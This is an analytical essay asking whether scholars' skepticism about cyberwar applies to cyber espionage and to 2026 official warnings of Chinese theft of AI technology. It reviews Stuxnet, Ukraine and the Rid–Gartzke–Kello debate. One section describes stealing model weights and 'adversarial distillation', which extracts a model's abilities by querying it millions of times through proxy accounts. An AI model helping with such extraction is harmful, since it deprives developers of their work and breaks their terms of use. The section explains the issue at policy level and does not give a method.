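# Why skepticism about cyberwar does not carry over to cyber espionage

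## The inference in question

Cyberwar means attacks through computer code that would do what war does: destroy, conquer, or force another state to yield. From about 2011, a group of scholars argued that such attacks are unlikely, or would settle little if they happened. The best known of these cyberwar skeptics are Thomas Rid, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Brandon Valeriano. Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* and Gartzke's article *The Myth of Cyberwar* both came out in 2013. The skeptics were arguing against considerable official alarm. In 2012, for example, US defense secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor".

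Cyber espionage is a different activity, in which someone secretly enters a computer system to take information from it. Along with bribing employees, it is one of the main means of state IP theft, in which a government, or someone acting for it, takes companies' trade secrets, designs, source code or other intellectual property. Officials worried about this too. In 2013 Tom Donilon, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese intrusions threatened American firms' competitive advantage.

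By 2026 much of that worry had moved to artificial intelligence. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American AI models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory making similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A theft warning is a public claim that a state is stealing, or will steal, advanced AI technology.

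Someone who remembers the cyberwar debate might meet these warnings with a shrug. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Experts showed that the danger of cyberwar was exaggerated.
2. Warnings that states will steal AI technology are also warnings about state hacking.
3. So those warnings are probably exaggerated too.

The argument has some force. The NSA is part of the department that Panetta ran, and the adversary is often the same. The skeptics also questioned some fears about espionage. *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, Lindsay's May 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, has one sentence rejecting both the fear of a digital Pearl Harbor and the fear of "death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage". So pointing out that war and spying are different is not enough to answer the argument.

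### Where it could fail

The premise about cyberwar has critics. Julia Muravska, who reviewed Rid's book for the London School of Economics, thought that Rid drew conclusions from an incomplete record. But even if the premise is true, it covers only destruction, conquest and coercion (getting another party to act, or refrain from acting, by harming it or threatening harm). Evidence that cyberattacks rarely achieve these things does not show that cyber espionage is rare.

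Whether the doubt carries over depends on the reasons behind it, so each reason has to be checked separately. One reason for doubting cyberwar is that computer code cannot hold territory, which doesn't matter for espionage because spies aren't trying to take any. Another is that an attacker who makes demands has to reveal who is making them. Spies don't have this problem because, as Gartzke points out, espionage works best when nobody knows the culprit. But other reasons may well carry over. The Belfer Center brief lists information overload and bureaucratic compartmentalization among the problems of Chinese cyber operators, and attributes both poor cyberweapons and poor use of stolen technology to them.

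Another version of the inference ignores the reasons for skepticism and relies on track record. It holds that officials raised false alarms about cyberwar, so we should discount what they say about theft. Judging a source by its record is sensible when its evidence is secret, but the relevant record here is how earlier warnings about theft turned out. Panetta was forecasting an event that had not happened, while the September advisory describes conduct that the agencies date back to 2024. On the basic facts of theft, the skeptics tended to agree with the officials. The Belfer Center brief finds "strong evidence" of aggressive Chinese espionage campaigns, and Gartzke calls espionage "by far the most compelling scenario" for the internet to change political conflict.

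### Sabotage, espionage and subversion

Rid's own categories make the gap in the inference easier to see. According to Muravska, Rid held that political cyberattacks are sophisticated versions of three very old activities, none of which amounts to war.

Sabotage means using access to a system to damage it or stop it working. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm, apparently American or Israeli, designed to disable Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Espionage takes information and leaves the system running, as in the US intelligence operations against China that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. Subversion undermines the authority of a government or other institution. Richard Austin (2013), reviewing Rid's book for a computer-security newsletter, gives the example of a movement whose online attacks show that the government cannot protect its official websites. The public then starts to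 take the movement's call for change more seriously.

Sabotage and espionage differ in purpose, but one break-in can serve both. A saboteur who wants to wreck a power plant must first learn how the plant works, which takes spying. The Belfer Center brief notes that a disruptive attack on physical infrastructure needs sophisticated intelligence, careful testing and planning. Sabotage of that kind is therefore usually espionage followed by further difficult steps. Evidence that attackers often fail at those later steps is weak evidence that they often fail at the spying.

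Austin reports that, of the three, only sabotage might in principle count as war on Rid's criteria. Espionage cannot, because it isn't violent. This is a claim about what to call espionage, and it leaves open how much damage a spy can do. Rid objected to talk of war partly because it drew attention away from non-violent confrontation online, which Rid considered the real challenge. On that view, when a state copies valuable designs from a company's network, that deserves more attention.

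### Spying on governments and stealing from companies

"Espionage" is still too broad a category for the question about AI. Much of what states look for in foreign networks is information about other governments' capabilities and intentions, which spies have always sought. Gartzke mainly has this in mind when discussing cyber espionage, and raises the classic difficulties with it. Acting on a secret tends to tip off its owner, who then takes countermeasures. Analysts also have to work out what the information means, and may have to pick out the important facts from masses of trivial ones.

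Spies who steal company technology have less to fear from discovery than those who steal political secrets, but more work to do afterwards. A government that learns its rival's negotiating position loses most of the advantage once the rival finds out and changes course, whereas a stolen turbine blade design works just as well after its owner discovers the theft. But the design is worth little until someone can make the blade at a tolerable price and quality, which may take skills and machines that the stolen files don't provide.

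The two kinds of spying overlap. Plans for a fighter aircraft, for example, are both a contractor's trade secret and a military secret. According to the Belfer Center brief, American spying on China can also indirectly help American firms, for instance through trade negotiations. Still, figures for "cyber espionage" or "Chinese cyberattacks" need to be broken down before they can support a claim about technology. Adam Segal wrote for the National Bureau of Asian Research in 2015 that intellectual property theft made up the majority of cyberattacks from China. But his total includes criminals working on their own as well as hackers who work for the state or have its sponsorship, so most of the attacks were not necessarily state IP theft.

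### Model weights and distillation

Spies can steal at least two quite different things from AI projects. The more obvious is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They take a great deal of computing power and skill to produce but very little of either to copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can capture some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that outsiders need only the outputs, and that the quality of the result depends partly on how many they can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

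An outsider can distill a model without breaking into a computer system to copy files. Axios describes the method as querying a model millions of times through the interface its developer offers to customers, and Kratsios accused the China-based actors of hiding behind proxy accounts while doing so. This may break the developer's terms of use and involve deceit about who the customer is.

The premise that theft warnings are warnings about state hacking does not fit the two official warnings from 2026 well, because both are about distillation. The title of the September advisory, as the NSA gives it, includes the phrase "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The word "state" also fits loosely. According to Defense One, the agencies accused companies of the extraction and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed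 it.

Even the word "theft" is in dispute. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites with approval. The Institute for Law & AI observes that people often assume distillation is theft, and questions whether they should. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American laboratories are calling a widely accepted industry technique intellectual property theft. The legal question need not be settled to assess the inference, because a scholar's doubts about attacks on power grids have almost no bearing on whether a customer is harvesting a chatbot's answers.

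Distillation is far from the only danger, however. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that American AI companies are also vulnerable to cyber intrusions and to insiders. Like distillation, insider theft need not involve hacking. The inference is therefore most likely to hold for intrusion, in which a foreign state breaks into a developer's network for weights or other secrets. Toner also gave skeptics some support, warning that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese progress in AI rested solely on theft.

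### Four questions about theft

To say that a warning is exaggerated is to accuse somebody of threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. But a danger can be smaller than advertised in several ways, and the evidence for one may be useless for another. With espionage there are four questions to keep apart:

- Does it happen?
- How hard is it?
- Does it pay the thief?
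- Are the published losses right?

Finding out whether theft happens, and how often, requires counting cases, which secrecy makes difficult. Gartzke notes that the target of cyber espionage may be unsure whether any took place. Known cases therefore omit thefts that nobody noticed. They can also include thefts by ordinary criminals that an investigator wrongly blamed on a government.

The difficulty of cyber espionage depends on the target and the spy. The internet lets a spy "telecommute", in Gartzke's phrase, with no border to cross and little risk of capture, though accessing files leaves traces that investigators can follow. Muravska reports that Rid thought the most sophisticated online spying takes so much money, tailoring and prior intelligence that only a very few states can manage it. This is a reason to worry less about most governments, but it doesn't help a company whose likely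 adversary is one of those few.

The benefit of cyber espionage depends largely on absorption, the work of turning acquired knowledge into working products or capabilities. Most of the Belfer Center brief's doubt about industrial espionage concerns this step. The brief argues that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, let alone from petabytes of stolen files, and that the difficulty was greatest for the most advanced products, such as fighter aircraft. That argument dates from 2015 and is about manufactured goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to model weights, which need computers and people to run them but no factory to reproduce them.

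Published figures for losses can be hard to interpret. Gartzke quotes a 2006 article by Kenneth Knapp and William Boulton, in which 500 US companies showed an increase in reported losses of 21 percent, "or $455.8 million", in 2002. If $455.8 million was the increase, total losses came to about $2.6 billion. If it was the total, they were less than a fifth of that. For stolen technology, deciding what counts as a loss is harder still, because the victim still has the original. A copied design costs its owner money only if somebody uses it to win sales, undercut a price or save years of research, so counting the full cost of developing the technology as a loss means assuming that the thief succeeded in using all of it.

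A skeptic can consistently accept that theft happens while denying that it benefits the thieves much or that the published loss figures are right. Lindsay took roughly this position in 2015, arguing that the spying was real and aggressive but that the fear of lost competitive advantage was overdone. Someone else might think that theft benefits the thieves greatly but that the dollar totals are invented. Neither position is a reason to doubt that the thefts happen.

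Warnings about theft differ in the same way. An accusation that six companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) is first a claim that something happened, which server logs could in principle settle. Kratsios also made a claim about what such extraction achieves. According to Axios, his memo argued that distillation lets foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A critic could accept that every logged query took place and still ask whether those models really match American ones, and how much of their quality came from the queries.

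## Why the skeptics expected destructive attacks to be rare and indecisive

People were warning about cyberwar before there was any to study. Lindsay's 2013 article on the Stuxnet worm traces the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" to James Bidzos, the president of a computer-security company, who used it in 1991. In 1993 two American defense analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, popularized the word "cyberwar" with their article *Cyberwar Is Coming!* They thought an army that knew more than its enemy and could disrupt the enemy's communications might win quickly, as German tank forces had in 1940.

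By 2010, warnings about cyberwar described attacks on cities. In *Cyber War*, the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that could, within about fifteen minutes, black out American cities, set refineries on fire and derail trains, killing thousands. Leon Panetta told senators in 2011 that the next Pearl Harbor could very well be a cyberattack. In a 2012 speech, he described derailed trains full of lethal chemicals and contaminated water supplies.

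Lindsay calls the theory behind these fears the Cyber Revolution thesis. According to this thesis, the internet lets weak states and groups hurt strong ones, attacking is getting easier and defending harder, and anonymous attackers needn't fear retaliation. The skeptics disputed all of this, but on different grounds. Rid asked whether any cyberattack counted as war, and Gartzke asked what an attacker could gain.

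### Rid on what counts as war

Rid's 2012 article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, which grew into the book, takes three conditions for an act of war from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist. The act must be violent, meaning that it could kill. It must be instrumental, meaning that the attacker uses violence or the threat of it to make an enemy do something. It must also be political, so the attacker has to claim responsibility for it at some point. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and few that met even one.

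The most violent alleged cyberattack may never have happened. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had tampered with Canadian software the Soviet Union was planning to steal. In Reed's account, the Soviets installed the software on a Siberian pipeline in 1982, and it caused the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space but killed nobody. Rid found little to corroborate the story, although Lindsay notes that such an explosion should have had many eyewitnesses.

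In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. The country's largest bank was offline for an hour or two at a time. Estonia's prime minister compared this to a blockade of ports, but Rid answered that a naval blockade, unlike a flood of web traffic, is backed by the threat of violence. Nobody was hurt, and no government took responsibility or tied the attacks to a demand.

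Stuxnet came closer to an act of war because it wrecked machines for a clear political aim. But it killed nobody and its makers kept quiet, so Rid still considered it only sabotage. He also thought it showed how hard such attacks were becoming. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2012), which summarized his article, one security expert joked that the designers knew their target so well that they must have known the operators' shoe size.

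Rid's definition is useful against loose talk, but it shows little about how dangerous cyberattacks are. Gartzke complained that it risked becoming an academic exercise, since "cyberwar does not need to be war to make war obsolete." If a state could make its neighbor give up a province by shutting down the neighbor's banks for a month, it would hardly matter that it had done what armies do without killing anyone. To predict that this won't happen, we need an argument about what cyberattacks can achieve.

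### Gartzke on what an attacker would gain

Gartzke started by observing that people who could do harm usually don't. Any driver waiting at a crosswalk could kill the pedestrians in front of the car by tapping the accelerator, yet pedestrians cross anyway. The United States could probably conquer Canada. Neither the driver nor the United States has a reason to attack. The people warning of cyberwar had shown, at most, that hackers could black out a city, and Gartzke asked what the hackers would gain from it. The internet makes it easier to attack someone far away, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to launch an attack that achieves nothing.

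States have generally used force either to seize people and territory or to hurt an enemy until it gives in. Hackers can't occupy anything, so a cyberattack on its own has to work by hurting. Gartzke argues that the damage is mostly temporary, because engineers restore the power and airports reopen. Conceding wouldn't recover what the victim lost in the meantime, so he thinks the loss gives it little reason to concede. The attack also leaves the victim angry and about as strong as it was before.

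Temporary damage seems enough to coerce an opponent if the attacker can inflict it again. Strikes do only temporary damage, but employers give in because the strike may go on. Similarly, a state that could black out a city every week would have leverage. Gartzke's argument therefore depends largely on his next claim, that a cyberattack is hard to repeat, or even to threaten.

Suppose that a foreign power has hacked into American networks and can switch off mobile phones at will. If it only announces this, American leaders may think it is bluffing, but if it demonstrates the ability, engineers learn where to look and can close the hole. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". By contrast, when the United States revealed in the 1990s that it had stealth aircraft, its rivals learned what they were facing but were slow to find a countermeasure, so the threat kept its force. Gartzke adds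 in *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, International Security's short version for policymakers, that a government that gave in to unproven threats would invite many false ones.

This step holds only to the extent that defenders fix the flaws they learn about, and they can be slow to do so. Some of the flaws that Stuxnet exploited were publicly known, and Iran had not patched them. Gartzke also concedes that militarily capable states are better placed to reveal one tool and replace it with another, but this exception favors the countries that were supposed to be the victims of the cyber revolution.

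Anonymity protects an attacker from retaliation, but it also makes coercion harder. The victim of an unknown attacker has nobody to surrender to, and can't be sure that the person making the demands carried out the attack. Gartzke points out that terrorists spend much of their time publicizing their exploits for this reason. David Blagden later argued in the journal *Survival* that even an attacker who hides its identity has to reveal what it wants if it is to coerce anybody, and that the defender can then deter it by threatening the interests that the demand has revealed.

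If cyberattacks create only a brief advantage, they are most useful to a state with an army ready to exploit it. Gartzke compares them to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches, although infantry still had to make the breakthrough. In 2008 Russia combined cyberattacks on Georgia with an invasion. A strong attacker can also discourage its victim from retaliating. After Stuxnet, Iran was in no position to respond with aggressive military action. Gartzke concludes that cyberwar is a weapon of the strong, and that a cyber Pearl Harbor will not happen unless a foreign power decides it can stand up to the conventional American military.

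Terrorists might attack without such backing, but Gartzke did not think they would achieve much. Terrorism depends on frightening people, and a power cut makes them angry or resigned instead.

### What Japan wanted from Pearl Harbor

Gartzke's best illustration was Pearl Harbor, Panetta's favorite comparison. In 1941 Japan had almost no oil, iron or rubber of its own and was under an American embargo. It could withdraw its forces from East Asia or seize the oil fields to the south, which meant conflict with the United States. Japanese planners knew they couldn't defeat the United States outright, so they hoped to cripple its Pacific fleet for long enough to take the oil, fortify their gains and then negotiate a settlement.

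The raid on Pearl Harbor did considerable damage, though the American aircraft carriers were not in port. It also enraged the American public and led to Japan's defeat. So the surprise attack failed even though it sank ships and was backed by a campaign of conquest.

Gartzke then supposes that the Japanese planes had instead carried "delay bombs", which disable a ship for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have faced an equally furious enemy whose fleet was intact. The only point of such a raid would have been to invade the American mainland while the ships were disabled, and Japan had no serious plan to do that. A cyberattack on the United States with no invasion behind it would be like such a raid. In *Fear and War in Cyberspace*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Gartzke (2013) called cyberwar with no follow-up strategy much more foolish than Japan's actual attack.

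The example is less reassuring if the attacker needs only a few days. A state that wanted to seize a nearby island before American ships could arrive might find it very useful to delay them with a cyberattack. Gartzke accepts that disabling an enemy's networks for a while could bring tactical or even strategic advantages to someone who is already fighting, but he denies that the hacking would win the war by itself.

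### Stuxnet as a test

Stuxnet was the obvious test of the skeptics' argument because it was the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. The worm had to reach control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that were not connected to the internet. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar at Oxford, argued over what Stuxnet showed. Kello saw evidence of a revolution, while Lindsay saw an expensive operation with modest aims. The George W. Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That figure is only a rough guide to Stuxnet's cost, since it may include other projects and leaves out the expertise that the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad already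 had, but it is more than a small group of hackers could spend.

The attackers also spent years on planning and reconnaissance. According to Lindsay, they designed the worm to make enrichment less efficient rather than to cause a catastrophic breakdown, which suggests that they worried about getting caught. Secrecy made the attack possible but also limited how much damage it could do. Once researchers discovered the worm, security experts around the world gave Iran free advice and patches.

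Analysts dispute how much Stuxnet achieved. Kello credits the operation with destroying hundreds of centrifuges, and David Albright and colleagues estimated that it delayed the nuclear program by about a year. A paper in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, argued that Iranian production rose in the year after the worm's alleged discovery, according to Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*. Production might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so the increase doesn't prove that the attack failed. A later cost-benefit analysis in the journal *International Security* concluded that the attack probably cost the offense more than the defense and was relatively ineffective.

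Lindsay drew conclusions from the case that contradict the Cyber Revolution thesis on almost every point. Cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. They are so complicated to prepare that defenders have a better chance than people assume. And they appeal most to governments when deterrence is working, which makes sense if an attacker wants to do some harm without starting a war. One case can't establish all of this, and the first weapon of its kind may cost far more than the tenth, but the thesis's proponents relied on the same case.

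### Kello's objection

Kello (2013), in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, thought that the skeptics were asking the wrong question and that Clausewitz was a poor guide to cyberweapons. In his view, these weapons widen the range of harm between war and peace, so showing that they are useless for conquest leaves out most of what they can do.

In the letters that followed, Lindsay asked where all the major attacks were if the internet favored attackers so heavily. He also doubted that harm short of war was new, since states have long used blockades and sanctions to make each other's citizens suffer, often with limited political results. Kello, he said, had not explained which new harms worried him or why computers made them worse. Lindsay argued that because hacking is a poor tool for coercion and conquest, it is more useful for activities well short of war, and he listed espionage first.

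Kello argued in reply that cyberattacks were growing more harmful, citing Estonia, Georgia, Stuxnet and then Shamoon, a virus that disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. He answered the question of where the catastrophic cyberattacks were by asking where all the nuclear attacks were. Perhaps states hold back because they fear retaliation, in which case the absence of attacks shows how dangerous the weapons are.

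This is a fair point about what the absence of attacks can prove, but Kello still concedes that catastrophic attacks are rare and explains their rarity differently. The argument is also less convincing for cyberweapons than for nuclear weapons. Everybody knows from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but for cyberweapons Kello had to rely on what scientists thought possible.

Kello's worry about accidental conflict is harder to answer, because Gartzke's reasoning about costs and benefits assumes that somebody chose the conflict. A government that finds foreign spies in its networks may think they are preparing an attack. Independent hackers may also provoke a crisis that governments struggle to contain, and Kello notes that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause in 2007.

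In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, two of the skeptics, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), still thought that people routinely exaggerated cyberwar as a substitute for weapons of mass destruction. But they argued that hacking a rival's nuclear weapons or command systems during a crisis could undermine deterrence and make war more likely. The problem follows from Gartzke's point about secrecy. A state that can disable its rival's missiles can't reveal this without losing the ability, so the rival may refuse to back down because it believes its missiles still work.

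### The record since 2013

The skeptics had few cases to go on when they wrote. Lindsay cites a finding by Valeriano and his co-author Ryan Maness that cyberattacks between rival states from 2001 to 2011 were restrained and mostly regional. Ukraine has since been a much harder test of the skeptics' expectations.

In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Staff restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand, which fits Gartzke's account well. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world, destroying data at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, which fits Gartzke's account less well because it implies that the effects of such attacks are cheap to repair. Even so, Ukraine made no concessions.

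Gartzke expected cyberattacks to matter most when a strong state attacked a weaker neighbor and had an army ready to exploit any confusion. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fit that description. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. They also deleted data at many Ukrainian organizations. Russia still failed to take Kyiv. That October, hackers caused a local power cut while Russian missiles were striking the grid, but the missiles did far more damage.

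The attacks continued. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland, but the farms kept producing electricity.

Through the end of 2025, the prediction that destructive attacks would be indecisive had held up better than the prediction that they would be rare. Attacks that destroy data became routine in Ukraine, although few damaged machinery. The reason they had so little effect on the war's outcome is less clear. Gartzke would point to the limits of hacking as a weapon. But Ukraine had years of practice by 2022 and a great deal of help from Western governments and technology companies, and Russia seems to have planned for a short war. A less prepared country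 might have suffered more.

A war over Taiwan would test the argument differently. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese government hackers had broken into US energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Gartzke's theory implies that China would have little reason to use this access without military action, but much more reason to use it during an invasion, when a few days of delay could matter.

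## What the same authors wrote about espionage

The scholars who thought cyberwar unlikely still thought that spying through computer networks was common. Rid believed it was growing as well, and both beliefs were part of the argument against cyberwar. Gartzke, Valeriano and Lindsay took it for granted that states spy this way a great deal. Any doubts they had were mostly about how much a spy gains. Apart from Lindsay, they were thinking mainly about governments' secrets and wrote little about companies' technology.

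### A booming activity

Rid wrote in his 2012 article that most political cyber incidents had been cases of espionage, which he called "a booming activity, both against private and public entities" (pp. 20–22). His comparison can only rest on known incidents, so it may well understate the share of espionage, because spying is easier to miss than sabotage.

Two of Rid's examples concern companies. In 2007 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned 300 firms about electronic spying from China. Two years later, newspapers reported that intruders had copied a large amount of data about the F-35, a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin was developing for the US military. Neither example clearly shows a foreign state stealing a technology firm's product. MI5 believed the threat was real, but its letter doesn't establish how many of the firms had lost anything. The F-35 data came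 from a military project, and a rival air force would want to read it even if it didn't intend to build a copy. Most of Rid's other examples were raids on governments, such as the intrusions into American networks that investigators called Titan Rain, and an infected flash drive that let spies into Pentagon systems in 2008.

Rid also thought that espionage was technically less demanding than complex sabotage. When he presented his book in Washington in September 2013, he used Stuxnet to illustrate why sabotage is hard. He explained that its makers had to know the exact speed at which a centrifuge's rotor would touch its casing, and who had supplied the equipment that controlled the speed (transcript, Brookings Institution, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place, or Will It?*, 2013). Code tailored so closely to one plant is useless against any other, so Rid called such tools "one-shot weapons". He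 didn't make the comparison with spying here, but software that copies documents needs much less tailoring, because one office computer is a lot like another.

### Less violence and more spying

In a 2013 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Rid argued that computers were making political conflict less violent. His central claim was that cyberattacks do this by making it easier to engage in sabotage and espionage, which "do not rise to the level of war" (quoted in *Cyberwar is War*, Calvo's 2014 critique of the article).

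At the Brookings Institution, Rid explained his reasoning about espionage. Spies used to have to enter a building to plant a microphone, or recruit somebody inside, and people could get hurt. Now they can often collect the information from another country. Rid added that the internet had "drastically increased" the possibilities for taking information without the target noticing.

One of Rid's reasons for expecting less violence depends on spying through computers being common and relatively easy. Citing him for the view that states don't do much hacking therefore gets his argument backwards.

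While explaining what counts as a cyberweapon, Rid also said that taking information out of companies was ultimately "the major problem we're talking about". He made the comment in passing during a discussion and offered no figures to support it, but it is hard to read as doubt about such theft.

### What spies still need people for

*Cyber War Will Not Take Place* does set limits on what hacking can do for a spy. Hurst's publisher page lists the seriousness of "pure" cyber espionage, meaning data theft without first infiltrating any humans, as one of the book's main questions. Muravska reports Rid's view that sabotage, espionage and subversion still depend on people to be truly successful. Somebody has to supply inside knowledge, a tip-off or the context needed to make sense of the rest.

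This seems to conflict with Rid's remark in Washington that spies often don't need agents on the ground, but the two claims are compatible if they concern different parts of the job. A hacker may be able to copy a company's files without help, but an engineer who worked on the project could say which files matter and which describe a design that failed.

It isn't clear how much this should reassure companies. If stolen files are worth much less without an insider, a firm that suffers only a break-in has lost less than it might fear. But a state that can hack a company can often also recruit a current employee or hire a former one. Rid's point describes a problem for spies who rely on hacking alone, which major intelligence services have never had to do.

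Rid also thought it was often very hard to tell whether hackers took data for commercial gain or for political advantage. At the Brookings Institution, he credited Richard Bejtlich, of the security company Mandiant, with the observation that China does not separate commercial from political espionage the way others do. Rid said that the NSA, by contrast, did not spy for commercial advantage. If he was right about China, a count of operations with a purely commercial motive will miss many thefts from companies.

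Rid was less worried about identifying the culprits than some of his critics assumed. Muravska complained that he treated attacks nobody could firmly pin on Russia or China as though those states might not be responsible. In the talk, however, Rid described attribution as difficult but possible, and cited as a "great example" Mandiant's report earlier that year, which had accused a Chinese military unit of spying on a large number of companies. He added that a government may know who attacked it but be unable to say so, because the evidence would reveal how it was listening. Outsiders therefore have difficulty judging an official accusation, but the lack of public evidence is no reason to assume that the accusation is weak.

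### The trouble with calling it war

Rid thought that taking data from companies was a large problem, but he still spent a book attacking the vocabulary people used to describe it. In 2013 many people used "cyberwar" for almost anything bad that happened on a network. Austin noted that media reports about cyber warfare included the loss of intellectual property among its consequences. Peter Singer, who chaired the Brookings event, recalled a 2010 cover story in *The Economist* that used the term for everything from military conflict to credit card fraud.

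Rid answered that a microphone is not a weapon, and neither is a program that does the same job. He would not call Flame, a sophisticated piece of spying software, a cyberweapon because it caused no physical damage. He allowed that it might have caused financial damage, which he called "very important actually". But he thought taking data was fundamentally different from hurting even one person, and that scholars owed it to people who had experienced war to respect that difference. This is a moral ranking of theft and violence, and it has no bearing on how often theft happens.

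The label "cyberwar" also has practical consequences. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013), in *Book Review*, argued that if Chinese espionage, Russian extortion and activists' disruption all count as cyberwar, it makes sense to put more of the internet under military control. He wanted to avoid that and praised Rid for providing the counterargument. But he also wrote that "threats of all sorts" fill cyberspace and that threats other than war need different policies, and he didn't suggest that the Chinese espionage was imaginary.

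Ian Wallace, a former British defense official on the Brookings Institution panel, argued that people expect professionals to fight wars for them. If they think of network security as a kind of war, they may conclude that it isn't their job. But a firm with valuable designs on its servers has to protect them mostly by itself, so on this view the talk of war could make theft easier.

### Secrets between governments

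Gartzke's 2013 article discusses espionage on two of its 33 pages, 70 and 71. He called espionage the most compelling scenario for the internet to change political conflict, which is his most useful remark for showing that the skeptics took spying seriously. However, he had in mind something quite different from the theft of technology.

Gartzke's opening example is WikiLeaks, which published a huge number of classified American documents. They were leaked by an insider, a soldier with legitimate access, who wanted them made public. Gartzke took the leak as a sign that governments would find it harder to hide their capabilities and plans. He then contrasted this with the old way of spying, in which an agent had to enter enemy territory. A captured agent could give the victim a reason to go to war, and even the place of capture could reveal what the spying government wanted to know. Spying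 over the internet avoids much of this risk.

He questioned how easily spies could interpret and use what they found. In a footnote, he also made the joking but serious point that working from home had not lived up to its promise for ordinary employees and might go no better for spies.

Gartzke argues that espionage could make war less likely. Governments go to war partly because they have secrets. One side believes that it can surprise the other, or that it is stronger than its opponent realizes, so the two can't agree on a settlement that reflects who would win. If governments expect their secrets to leak, they will find it harder to plan surprise attacks and easier to identify a settlement. Spying alone did not have this effect in the past. The Allies broke German and Japanese codes in the world wars, but they had to hide this to keep benefiting from it, so the codebreaking helped them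 win without making anyone less willing to fight.

Very little of this applies to a company's trade secrets. A rival with a copy of the F-35's design data might learn how the aircraft would perform in a war, and perhaps become more cautious. The rival might also use the data to build a better aircraft, which Gartzke's argument does not account for.

Gartzke may not be endorsing the worst fears about corporate espionage when he refers in the passage to the "ubiquity and success" of "for profit" spying in the internet age. He contrasts this spying with "nonprofit" espionage, his term for disclosing state secrets to the public, so "for profit" could mean any spying in which the spies keep what they find for their own side's benefit. Even if he does mean corporate espionage, he makes the claim in half a sentence and gives no evidence for it.

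Gartzke is also less impressed by espionage in his conclusion than he is two pages earlier, on page 70. In the conclusion he counts it among the most successful forms of cyberwar (a classification that Rid would have rejected) but writes that even these "do not presage much of a transformation". He expects militaries, governments and societies to adapt, as infantry did by abandoning close formation when better guns made it suicidal. The two passages can be reconciled, since espionage may be the most promising candidate for a revolution without amounting to one. But quoting page 70 alone makes Gartzke sound more alarmed than he is.

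Gartzke also drew on Martin Libicki, a RAND researcher who argued in 2009 that the lower the odds of getting caught, the heavier the penalty must be to deter an attacker. Gartzke objected that "getting caught" happens to criminals more often than to armies, because a state that wants concessions has to identify itself. This is a good objection about coercion, but a spy does want to avoid getting caught, so Libicki's reasoning fits espionage better than war.

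### Judging spies by the concessions they win

By 2019 the skeptics had much more data. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) examined 272 publicly documented operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and classified 148 of them as espionage. They added that there were surely countless others that were not publicly known. They argued against a more aggressive US policy of striking rivals' networks first, partly on the grounds that the existing situation was fairly stable. They described it as "a world of spies collecting valuable information", with some limited disruption.

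They also argued that destructive attacks are unusual partly because spying is valuable. An attack that wipes a rival's computers may end the attacker's access to them, so a state that is learning something useful from a network would often rather leave it running. To that extent, the rarity of destructive attacks is a sign that espionage is worth doing.

One finding in the paper could be misread as evidence against warnings about theft. Valeriano and Jensen wrote that offense, explicitly including espionage, "does not produce lasting results sufficient to change the behavior of a target state". Only 11 of the 272 operations seemed to have won even a temporary political concession. Most of those 11 were long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia, and all also involved other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions.

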